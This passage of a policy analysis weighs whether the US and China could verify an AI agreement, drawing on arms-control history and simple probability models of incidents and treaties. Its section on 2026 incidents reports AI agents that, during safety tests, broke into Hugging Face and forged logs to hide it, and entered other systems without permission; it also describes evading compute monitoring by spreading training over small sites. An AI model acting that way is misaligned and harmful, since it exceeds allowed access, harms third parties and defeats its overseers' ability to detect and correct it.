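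Developers could also spread one training run over many sites, each too small to come under monitoring. Robi Rahman of MIRI simulated this and, according to MIRI, found that less than $4 billion of hardware in small groups could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest threshold in existing regulation. He describes the cost as unappealing but not prohibitive. The simulation is based on published experiments, but nobody has shown that a government could do this in secret. At the 2025 prices in MIRI's draft, $4 billion would buy about 128,000 H100s. Spreading them out makes each site harder to see from above but doesn't hide the purchases, which is another reason to track chips from the factory. Barnett also suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored groups of chips and watching internet traffic for signs of a shared training run.

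Inspection can do least about models that are already public. The largest public models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. According to Barnett, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. If a dangerous model became public, inspectors would have to control its use on small groups of chips all over the world. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains such a model. Their draft lets people keep using existing models on the assumption that these are safe enough.

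### Whether there is time to build the system

Inspectors could start counting chips almost at once, but the methods that protect secrets would take longer, up to five years according to Harack and colleagues. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the secure hardware in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Building monitors into new AI chips would be slower, since new AI hardware has a lead time of years, according to Cankaya.

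AI is improving quickly by comparison. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models improved each year by about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They equate this with a doubling about every five months in the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a person would take. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which uses the same method, kept rising at a steady pace up to September 2026. If the doubling continued, models could handle tasks nearly 30 times longer by the end of a two-year hardware project.

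Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their absolute ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP. If danger begins there today, a dangerous 100-day run needs about 116,000 H100s, almost twelve times as many as at the smallest site that satellites reliably find. By a rough calculation, the number of chips needed would fall below the number at that site in just over two years at the threefold rate, 16 months at the sixfold rate and 13 months at the tenfold rate. If danger begins at 10²⁸ FLOP instead, this would take another 15 months at the sixfold rate. Nobody knows which starting point is right, and Barnett argues that governments may be unable to tell when they have waited too long.

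He also sorts the obstacles by whether governments could undo them later:

| How hard to reverse | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reversible | States refuse inspection, companies have too much political influence, someone finds a way to defeat the monitors |
| Difficult | Chips spread too widely to track, training across many sites becomes practical, society comes to depend on advanced AI |
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms become known, someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model |

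Most of the political obstacles are reversible. A new leader can accept inspectors whom a predecessor refused, but can't undo advances in algorithms. Relations between Washington and Beijing might therefore improve in the 2030s only after better algorithms had made a limit on computation much less useful. This weakens the case for assuming that an agreement becomes easier with every extra year.

Governments don't need the finished system on the first day. The cheapest preparation is tracking new chips as they leave the factory, which depends on a supply chain that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay concentrated for years. If both governments were doing this by 2028, even without having agreed on a ceiling, a later treaty would have far fewer unknown chips to deal with.

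### Agreements from easiest to hardest to verify

These gaps don't affect every agreement equally.

| Agreement | What verification would rely on | Main gap | Could it meet the four-part test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Evidence from the victims, whistleblowers | Incidents that never leave the laboratory | No, because it neither limits nor monitors development |
| Cap on very large data centres | Satellites, power records, occasional visits | Work spread over smaller sites | Yes |
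| Cap on training runs | Chip counts, access to sites, searches for undeclared chips | Hidden chips and better algorithms | Yes with a high ceiling, doubtful with a low one |
| Ban on certain research | Interviews, code reviews, intelligence | Work that needs few chips and leaves little trace | Unlikely by 2030 |

Incident notification comes first because a country can often detect the incidents that matter most to it. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese network, Chinese engineers may find traces of it whether or not the US government reports the break-in. Neither country could be sure that the other had reported every accident inside its laboratories, but an unreported accident would rarely change the balance of power.

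A cap on very large data centres is the easiest real limit to check. If governments set it at 100,000 H100-equivalents, an illegal site would be at least ten times the smallest size that satellites reliably find. Inspectors would hardly need to know what the chips were doing, but a country willing to pay for many sites just below the limit could get round the cap.

The most important feature of a cap on training runs is its level. If the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP or higher, breaking it takes thousands of chips running for months, and chip counts, satellites and informants each have some chance of finding them. Breaking a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP takes few enough chips that they could be hidden among the million or so whose location is unknown.

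A ban on research is the hardest to verify, because a new algorithm begins as an idea and may need only modest experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher et al., 2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for finding covert projects, supervising known laboratories or checking what declared chips are doing. They include international search warrants, and automated reviews of training code that would call in a human only when something looked wrong. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, so a government might notice if many of its rival's best researchers stopped publishing and changed jobs. Watching researchers would help less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

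Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. A cap on training runs could therefore pass the test on its own in 2030, but it would probably need to be combined with limits on research, the hardest kind of agreement to verify, to still restrain much in 2040.

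## Does a disaster have to come first?

Many people who expect the US and Chinese governments to refuse inspectors today think a disaster would change those governments' minds. They may mean that no verified agreement will happen without a disaster, that a bad enough disaster would bring one about, or only that a disaster would speed up an agreement that was possible anyway. A single counterexample is enough to refute either of the first two claims. The third is harder to test, because it depends on a guess about what governments would have done without the disaster.

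The delays in this table run from the event to the signing or adoption of a text.

| Event | Agreement | Delay | Verified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombing of Japan, August 1945 | Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear energy | Never agreed | Inspectors, if governments had accepted it |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Washington–Moscow hotline, June 1963 | 8 months | No |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Partial Test Ban, August 1963 | 9 months | National technical means |
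| No disaster | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | – | Inspections, compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons |
| Three Mile Island accident, March 1979 | No treaty | – | – |
| Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, September 1986 | 5 months | No |
| No disaster | INF Treaty, December 1987 | – | On-site inspection |
| Discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme, 1991 | Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections, May 1997 | 6 years | Yes, with wider rights for inspectors |
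| Fukushima accident, March 2011 | Non-binding action plan, September 2011 | 6 months | Voluntary reviews |
| COVID-19, from early 2020 | WHO Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | Over 5 years | No |

### Agreements without disasters

The governments that negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty were worried that many more countries would get nuclear weapons. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made his forecast easier to believe, but it was not an attack.

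No obvious disaster led to the INF Treaty either. Chernobyl, 20 months before the signing, may have strengthened Gorbachev's fear of nuclear war. But he had already offered to accept on-site inspections in January 1986, three months before the accident.

Rivals have signed six agreements with inspections since 1945, and only the Chemical Weapons Convention followed a recent disaster involving the weapon it bans. Iraq used poison gas against Iran in the 1980s and killed thousands of Kurds with it at Halabja in 1988. But the talks that produced the convention had begun eight years before Halabja.

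Someone who believes a disaster is necessary could answer that Hiroshima was the disaster behind every nuclear treaty. This argument has some merit, because armies had already used nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons in war before rivals agreed to inspect them. Governments did ban blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, but that ban had no inspectors. On this view, AI has not yet had a disaster comparable to Hiroshima, and an inspected treaty before one would be unusual. But an event in 1945 can't explain why the INF Treaty came in 1987 instead of 1967, so this version of the claim is little help in forecasting whether an AI agreement will come by 2030 or 2040.

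### Disasters without agreements

The atomic bombs killed perhaps 200,000 people by the end of 1945. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity and carry out inspections. Under his plan, no state could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks ended without an agreement.

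The American and Soviet governments both understood how destructive the atomic bomb was. Stalin concluded that he needed one, and two weeks after Hiroshima he set up a committee to direct a crash programme. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. A frightening demonstration of AI could similarly convince a government that it needs the technology too.

COVID-19 killed many more people, probably at least 15 million. Governments took almost two years to decide to negotiate a treaty, and the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It has not entered into force. Negotiators left an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens for later and agreed that states could not sign the agreement until the assembly had adopted the annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States, which left the World Health Organization in January 2026, is not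 taking part. Even if the agreement takes effect, it will not give anyone the right to inspect a laboratory or the site of an outbreak.

The severity of an accident is a poor guide to how governments will respond. Chernobyl and Fukushima both received the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments adopted two binding conventions, one on notification and one on emergency assistance, but after Fukushima they adopted an action plan with no legal force.

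### What the shocks sped up

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev broadcast one of the most important over Moscow radio to save time. Eight months later, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline to fix this problem. They would likely have set one up eventually without the crisis, since American officials had already discussed the idea, but probably not so soon.

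The crisis also revived the test-ban talks. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Americans first wanted eight to ten and later came down to seven. Kennedy and Khrushchev couldn't settle the difference even after coming close to nuclear war, so their treaty didn't ban underground tests.

Chernobyl also led to a quick agreement without inspections. The Soviet government said nothing in public until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days after the explosion. The 1986 convention obliges a state to tell its neighbours about an accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border, but it relies on the state to report itself. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that any accident had happened there. The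 scientists could at least contradict Russia because the ruthenium had drifted abroad, whereas an accident inside an AI laboratory would leave no such trace.

Only the Iraqi discovery led to more inspection. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found a secret uranium enrichment programme, part of it at the same complex as the reactors they had been checking. The agency began work on reforms in 1993 and hoped to finish in two years, but it took four. The resulting Additional Protocol lets inspectors ask to visit undeclared places and take samples there. The link between the discovery and the new powers is unusually clear, because the powers address the weakness that Iraq had exploited.

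But each state decides whether to accept the protocol. The United States took until 2009 to bring its version into force, and that version lets it refuse access on grounds of national security. Governments needed six years to agree on stronger inspections, even though the violation was clear, support was broad, and the IAEA already had a trained staff and decades of experience. If an AI disaster happened in 2027 and diplomats worked at the same speed, they would finish in 2033.

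These cases support the claim about speed. Within a year of a shock, governments agreed to a hotline, a duty to notify and a ban that each side could check from outside. But none of those agreements allowed inspectors into a rival's facilities.

### What made a shock productive

Diplomats move fastest when they already have a text to work from. After the Three Mile Island accident, IAEA experts drew up voluntary guidelines on sharing information about nuclear accidents, published in 1985. When governments wanted a convention the following year, their experts drafted it in under four weeks. Governments had also adopted a framework treaty on the ozone layer two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole in May 1985. The Montreal Protocol followed 28 months after the discovery was published. The negotiators of the pandemic agreement had no comparable text to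 start from and took more than three years.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists having a well-developed response available as one condition for a warning shot (an alarming event that leaves time to act) to lead to policy. It adds that in a crisis, governments often adopt whatever is ready and looks easy. This would explain the hotline and the notification convention, which required very little of the parties. It also suggests that if only a notification scheme is ready when an AI disaster happens, governments will probably adopt that.

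It also helps if the cause of a disaster is clear, because governments that can't agree on what happened will struggle to agree on how to prevent it from happening again. Nobody could seriously dispute that the fallout of 1986 came from Chernobyl, and inspectors in Iraq found the equipment from its secret nuclear weapons program. The origin of COVID-19, however, is still in dispute.

The danger also has to feel shared. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both believed their own countries might be destroyed. Fallout from Chernobyl reached farms and towns across Europe. Three Mile Island frightened Americans and led to stricter American rules, but it released little radiation and hurt nobody abroad, so other governments mostly studied the accident and changed their own procedures.

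Finally, the frightened leaders must win ratification before they leave office, and a slow negotiation gives voters more chances to replace them. Kennedy persuaded the Senate to approve the Partial Test Ban by 80 votes to 19, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The Biden administration took part in the pandemic talks for three years, and the Trump administration then abandoned them.

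### When the rival gets the blame

A shock can also make an agreement less likely. On 1 May 1960, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Two weeks later, Khrushchev broke up a summit in Paris where leaders had hoped to make progress on a nuclear test ban. In early 2020, Trump called COVID-19 the "Chinese virus", while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan. That summer, the Trump administration gave notice that the US would leave the World Health Organization, which it accused of deferring to Beijing.

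Vaynman's theory of arms control explains why blame matters. If rivals sign agreements when they are unsure whether the other will cheat, a shock that makes each surer of the other's bad intentions will make an agreement less likely. A shock that both see as an accident doesn't change those beliefs, and it raises the value of preventing the next one.

AI makes accidents and attacks unusually easy to confuse. In Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, Zilan Qian of the think tank GovAI asks what would happen if an American AI agent hacked a Chinese website, or the reverse. Each government would need a way to convince the other that the agent had acted on its own. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks the danger grows as trust falls, because nobody would know whether a model had gone wrong or someone had ordered the attack.

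A channel for explaining accidents helps only if officials use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Business Times' *Tech rivalry, distrust sap summit hopes for Trump-Xi AI push* reports that American officials complain China has often not answered the existing military hotline. Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI suggests a no-blame hotline for suspected AI incidents. That is a sensible design, but blame would be very hard to avoid if a Chinese model had shut down American hospitals. Congress would then be more likely to demand tighter chip controls than a treaty.

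### The AI incidents of 2026

The best-known incident of 2026 was the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models hacked the company in July and forged logs to cover their tracks. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself. The agents in this case were taking part in a safety exercise, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face.

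Other cases came to light afterwards. In the spring, OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. In June, an OpenAI agent had gained access to an Australian government health portal. Channel 4 News reported that the agent came close to private medical records, and described the incident as the first time AI agents had hacked a foreign government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to complain. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported in September that Google, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases in which their agents broke into other companies' systems during safety tests.

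None of these was a catastrophic incident, meaning one with mass deaths or damage on a national scale. They were still serious warnings, because the companies didn't intend the attacks and sometimes didn't notice them. OpenAI discovered the June breach in Australia only in August and told the Australian government in September, whereas Swedish workers detected the Chernobyl accident in two days.

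The incidents did not meet the conditions for a productive shock very well. It became clear who was responsible only because OpenAI admitted it, and a government might be slower to admit that a military system had escaped its control. The known victims were in the United States, Germany and Australia. No reported incident hit China, so Chinese leaders had less reason to feel that they had escaped a disaster of their own. According to Channel 4 News, many Chinese people see American executives' warnings about extinction as self-serving and an attempt to hold China back.

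Also, neither government had endorsed any text on limits or inspections. Trump and Xi could probably both deliver an agreement if they wanted one, but Trump was saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

### Did the break-in lead to the incident channel?

The idea of a US-China channel for AI incidents is older than the July break-in, although the timing of Trump and Xi's announcement in September seems to suggest that the break-in prompted it. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a meeting three years earlier in Woodside, California, where Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about an emergency line for AI. That meeting led to talks in Geneva in 2024. People who attended the talks told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export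 controls.

In May 2026, two months before the break-in, officials were quietly discussing how to revive the channel. The Los Angeles Times reports that they were prompted by alarm in Washington and Beijing over Mythos, a new model from Anthropic. According to the Business Times, Anthropic had said in April that Mythos had found "thousands" of major vulnerabilities in operating systems and other software, and banks and governments were rushing to strengthen their defences. White House officials said that such systems made a channel with China essential. China had proposed a formal dialogue, with Bessent leading the American side.

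Accounts differ on how far the two leaders got that month. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, wrote on 11 July that they had agreed at their Beijing summit to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* says they discussed a dialogue but did not formalise it. In either case, the plan existed before anyone had heard of the break-in. Chow also gives a motive unrelated to accidents, reporting that former American officials argued talks would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities.

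The case that the break-in mattered rests on what changed between May and September. In May a senior American official said the form of the channel was "yet to be determined". By early September the Americans wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and had suggested asking laboratories in both countries to police themselves and share information. On 20 September Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks left out chip controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. An alert system for rogue agents is a natural response to the summer's incidents, and the trigger Triolo suggested, an agent getting into websites without permission, closely resembles what had just happened.

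That is moderately good evidence that the incidents shaped the proposal and made it more urgent, but weak evidence that they caused it. Alarm over Mythos, American worry about a future Chinese model with similar abilities, and pressure to produce results at the summit could have led to much the same channel. Better evidence would be an official account of someone who opposed the channel in June and supported it in August, or a concession that either side had refused before July. Neither has appeared in the reporting.

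The incidents might still have kept the two governments from dropping the idea. Washington had already let the dialogue lapse once, after the 2024 election, and relations were getting worse again. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models. China called the accusation groundless, but the two governments still met to discuss AI on 20 September.

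Whatever its cause, the response provided for notification but not for limits or verification. The convention that followed Chernobyl did the same, although it was binding. Three Mile Island may be a closer comparison, because that accident mainly affected the country responsible and led to guidelines that diplomats later turned into a treaty. If officials use the next few years to define incidents and practise reporting them, they will have something to build on after a worse one, but they will have no inspection system unless somebody designs that too.

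### Changing minds without a disaster

Mythos alarmed two governments without attacking anyone. Such alarm could lead to what *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (Guest, 2023), written for the research group Rethink Priorities, calls a risk awareness moment. This is the point after which the relevant people are so worried about extreme risks from AI that "extreme measures to reduce these risks become possible, though not inevitable". Such measures, for example opening data centres to a rival's inspectors, would previously have seemed unthinkable or far too great a sacrifice.

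An AI failure could cause such a moment, but so could an influential book or a speech. Opinion could also shift gradually, without any single event. Who needs to be frightened depends on the measure. Chief executives might be enough for an agreement among laboratories, while a treaty needs presidents, ministers and perhaps the public to be frightened too.

Ronald Reagan's experience in 1983 shows how a leader can become more concerned about a danger without a disaster. That October he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Within weeks, a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet intelligence and set off a war scare. Reagan began to speak more about the danger facing both the United States and the Soviet Union. He still deployed the new missiles in Europe on schedule, and the treaty that removed them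 came four years later, after a change of leader in Moscow.

Some influential Americans seem to have changed their minds in 2026. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue with China and found little interest. In May he told the Los Angeles Times that this had "all changed in the past few weeks". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on safety grounds, though he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a vastly more capable superintelligence. Representative Ansari shared his essay and asked how many more warnings lawmakers needed, VOA reported.

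By Guest's definition, however, the moment has not arrived for the people who would have to approve a treaty. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre in Washington, said in May that there was almost no support among American policymakers even for formal discussions with China on governing AI. The White House has since held such discussions, but nothing it has considered in public comes close to inspections.

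Guest also doubts that fear would be enough. Leaders who realize how powerful AI could be may decide that the benefits are worth the risk. Two governments that both want a limit may still fail to agree because neither trusts the other to keep it, a problem that remained after Hiroshima. And there may not be enough time to put the measures in place.

### The risk of waiting

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht, a writer on AI policy, criticizes those who see no need to worry about today's politics because they expect a disaster to settle the argument. He thinks a useful shock may never come. Safeguards on AI models could stop amateurs from causing small disasters but leave determined groups able to cause very large ones, so the first major harm could be too big to serve as a warning. Job losses might build up too slowly to make headlines.

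People might not recognize an AI disaster as one when it happens. A power cut caused by an AI-assisted hacker would look like the work of a skilled human, and governments would respond with better firewalls. Investigators might trace a pathogen to an AI model only after the public had lost interest. Leicht concludes that anyone counting on a shock should invest in identifying AI's role quickly. The incidents of 2026 were easier to attribute because the company the agents belonged to eventually acknowledged that they were its own.

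Leicht also argues that near-misses have very little political effect. The evidence is mixed. The Cuban missile crisis, a near-miss, helped produce two agreements within a year. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody but still featured in coverage of a presidential summit. It led to far less than the Cuban crisis, perhaps because neither leader believed that his own country had nearly been destroyed.

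His last worry is that governments will learn the wrong lesson. He compares them to France in the 1930s, which responded to the German threat by completing a line of fortresses that German tanks then went around. *Warning Shots* raises the concern that people who no longer trust the same experts could dismiss or reinterpret an event that might once have united them. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. A page on its website, *Will there be warning shots?*, calls it a fantasy that a large enough shock would bring the world to its senses, and cites the poor handling of COVID-19.

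The strongest reason not to wait for a disaster is the time between a shock and an inspected agreement, which was six years in the Iraqi case. Over six years, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability would fall about 700-fold if it fell threefold a year, and about 47,000-fold at the sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. Inspectors arriving then would be looking for much smaller training runs than the one that had caused the alarm. Guest also argues that an AI system able to cause a disaster large enough to frighten governments may not be far from one able to cause a disaster that nobody recovers from.

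Shocks can still help people who want an agreement. A commenter on *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* suggests preparing for "windows of opportunity", which may open for many reasons, instead of hoping for harm. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council also favors preparing early in the case of military AI. He expects fatal mistakes to recur until a catastrophic one forces everyone to reconsider, and told VOA that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price". For a treaty on AI development, preparation would include a draft both governments had studied, a register of chips and some trained inspectors. With those in place, diplomats might take closer to the five months they needed after Chernobyl than the six years they needed after Iraq.

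## Why the odds of an agreement depend on the odds of an incident

If a disaster would make governments more willing to accept inspectors, any forecast of an agreement depends partly on how likely a disaster is. Someone who gives an agreement a 6% chance by 2030 has assumed some chance of a catastrophic incident before then, even if they never thought about it.

### A model with two branches

Let A be an agreement that passes the four-part test, and let I be a catastrophic AI incident that comes early enough to affect the talks. These events are probably not independent, because it is hard to believe that governments would be exactly as likely to admit inspectors after a catastrophe as without one. If they were independent, learning that one had happened wouldn't change the probability of the other. P(A|I) would then equal P(A), and the chance of both would be P(A) × P(I).

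The chance of an agreement is the sum of two branches, one with an incident and one without:

P(A) = P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an incident in time for 2030 is 30%. An agreement has a 15% chance if the incident happens and a 2% chance if it doesn't:

(0.3 × 0.15) + (0.7 × 0.02) = 0.045 + 0.014 = 5.9%

The chance of both an incident and an agreement is 4.5%, about three-quarters of that 5.9%. Multiplying 30% by 5.9%, as if the two events were independent, would give 1.8%.

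| Outcome by the end of 2030 | Two-branch model | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| Incident and agreement | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| Incident, no agreement | 25.5% | 28.2% |
| Agreement, no incident | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Neither | 68.6% | 65.9% |

The third row matters most to anyone hoping for a treaty without a disaster. Assuming independence makes that outcome look about three times as likely as it is in the model.

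For 2040, suppose the chance of an incident is 60%, and the chance of an agreement is 45% if an incident occurs and 10% if none does. The overall chance of an agreement is then 31%, and an incident comes first in 87% of the cases where one is reached. The conditional chances are higher than for 2030 because diplomats would have more time and inspectors would have better equipment.

The next table changes one input at a time, first cutting it by half and then raising it by half.

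| Input | Value for 2030 | Agreement by 2030 | Value for 2040 | Agreement by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident | 30% | 4.0–7.9% | 60% | 20.5–41.5% |
| Chance of an agreement after an incident | 15% | 3.7–8.2% | 45% | 17.5–44.5% |
| Chance of an agreement without one | 2% | 5.2–6.6% | 10% | 29–33% |

The chance of an agreement after an incident affects the result most, followed closely by the chance of an incident. But the table understates the effect of the last input, the chance of an agreement without an incident, because it varies that input by only half of 2%, or one percentage point. A reasonable person could put that chance at 6%, which alone would raise the total for 2030 to 8.7%.

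### How each affects the other

An incident raises demand for an agreement, since frightened governments will tolerate more intrusive inspections. An agreement should also make later incidents less likely. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose is meant to halt the growth of dangerous AI abilities. Nobody has tested such a treaty, but experts expect rules to help with narrower risks. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* summarises a study in which experts forecast how much AI would add to biological risk. When they were asked to assume mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and safeguards on AI models, their forecasts of the risk fell back close to the level without AI.

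The size of this second effect depends on when the agreement starts. A 60% chance of an incident over 14 years corresponds to a steady rate of about 6.5% a year. If an agreement entered into force at the end of 2032 and halved that rate, the chance of an incident in the remaining eight years would fall from 41% to 23%. Rules could also change what kind of incident comes first. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* suggests that strict rules on security and model releases might prevent any notable incident until AI systems can get round them. Such systems could probably cause quite large disasters.

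Some causes affect the odds of both an incident and an agreement. Fast progress in AI, for example, raises the risk of an incident and may also worry governments enough to negotiate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress was slow, and a 5% chance if progress was rapid by 2030. Both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

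A common cause can make two events move together even if neither affects the other. Imagine 1,000 possible futures, half with fast progress and half with slow:

| | Futures | With an incident | With an agreement | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 500 | 250 | 50 | 25 |
| Slow progress | 500 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 60 | 26 |

Within each row, incidents and agreements are independent. For example, half of the fast futures have an incident, and so do half of the fast futures with an agreement. But across all the futures, 8.7% of those with an incident have an agreement (26 of 300), compared with 4.9% of those without an incident (34 of 700). An incident appears to almost double the chance of an agreement, although it has no effect in this example.

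Rivalry between Washington and Beijing has the opposite effect, because it makes agreements less likely and also encourages developers to cut corners, which makes incidents more likely. Suppose half the futures have intense rivalry, with a 40% chance of an incident and a 2% chance of an agreement, and the other half have a 20% chance of an incident and a 10% chance of an agreement. An agreement then happens in 4.7% of futures with an incident and 6.6% of those without, even though, again, neither affects the other. The real P(A|I) reflects all of these influences, so it doesn't measure how an incident would change the chance of an agreement.

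The odds of an agreement also depend on how severe the incident is, and a worse incident doesn't always make a treaty more likely. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity might leave neither the US nor China with a government able to negotiate or ratify one. If the 30% chance of an incident in the example is made up of a 25% chance of a serious incident and a 5% chance of an extreme one, P(A|I) is a weighted average over both. A 17% chance of an agreement after a serious incident and a 5% chance after an extreme one would produce the 15% in the example.

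Late incidents add even less. If an inspected agreement took two years from the incident to enter into force, which would be very fast by historical standards, only incidents before the end of 2028 could help produce one by 2030. The illustrative input for 2030 is a 30% chance of a catastrophic incident in 2027 or 2028. At a steady rate, that implies roughly even odds of one by the end of 2030 (1 − 0.7² = 51%).

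### Forecasts of an incident

Metaculus forecasters think a smaller incident is likely. On the question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, 135 forecasters put the chance of an event causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage at 75%. By October 2025, the forecast was 80%, with 141 forecasters. The AI system has to behave unexpectedly, which excludes attacks that a person ordered an AI to carry out and failures caused by human negligence.

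A single airliner crash could meet that threshold, but it would be unlikely to persuade governments to let foreign inspectors into data centres. A companion question uses a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, which is much closer to a catastrophic incident. The forecast on that question was 25% with 36 forecasters and later 40% with 41.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was less worried about the near future. It considered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the general public gave it 35%. Both the experts and the superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and an even chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough unconditional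 forecast:

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16% by 2031

0.62 × 0.5 = 31% by 2035

The superforecasters' figures are 18% and 35%. The panel expected the harm to come mostly from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

The two sets of forecasts disagree sharply. Metaculus' 40% should be lower than the panel's 16%, because its event has higher thresholds for deaths and damage and excludes deliberate attacks. The panel probably deserves more weight because its experts and superforecasters gave similar answers, whereas the Metaculus forecast rose by 15 points while the number of forecasters grew by only five. Both sets predate the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which could have raised either.

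Another group of experts was more alarmed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants can revise their answers. The study asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks. The experts thought that if developers and governments carried on as usual, 18 of the risks would each have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

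Those figures don't give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because that depends on how much the risks overlap. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, it would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they overlapped completely, it would be little more than 10%. The risks with the most severe expected harms include dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and cyberattacks, which could easily all contribute to the same disaster. MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap* also puts a global loss of privacy and an authoritarian lock-in in the same top grade as mass deaths, and experts had to grade each risk by its worst kind of harm. A gradual loss of privacy might never cause a crisis that led governments to negotiate.

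Prediction markets are less helpful. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reported that Manifold traders gave a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029 and a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000. The first can't be more likely than the second, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Each market had fewer than 15 traders.

The example's 30% chance of an incident in time for an agreement by 2030 now looks too high. If the risk is steady over time, Metaculus' 40% implies about a 15% chance of a large malfunction in the two years that would leave time for an agreement, and the panel's 16% implies about 7%. If P(I) is 10% and the other inputs stay the same, the chance of an agreement by 2030 falls from 5.9% to 3.3%. For 2040, allowing four years for negotiation and ratification, the panel's figures suggest about a one in three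 chance that an incident comes in time. That would lower the chance of an agreement by 2040 from 31% to about 22%.

The 2% chance of an agreement without an incident may be too low, though. Five of the six inspected agreements between rivals since 1945 had no recent disaster behind them. Governments can also act on AI before anyone dies. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models under its export-control powers, though that was one country acting alone. If the chance without an incident were 5%, the result for 2030 would be:

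(0.1 × 0.15) + (0.9 × 0.05) = 0.015 + 0.045 = 6%

This total is almost the same as in the first example, but three-quarters of it now comes from the branch without an incident. Two people who both estimate 6% could therefore disagree about how an agreement would come about.

### Forecasts of the response

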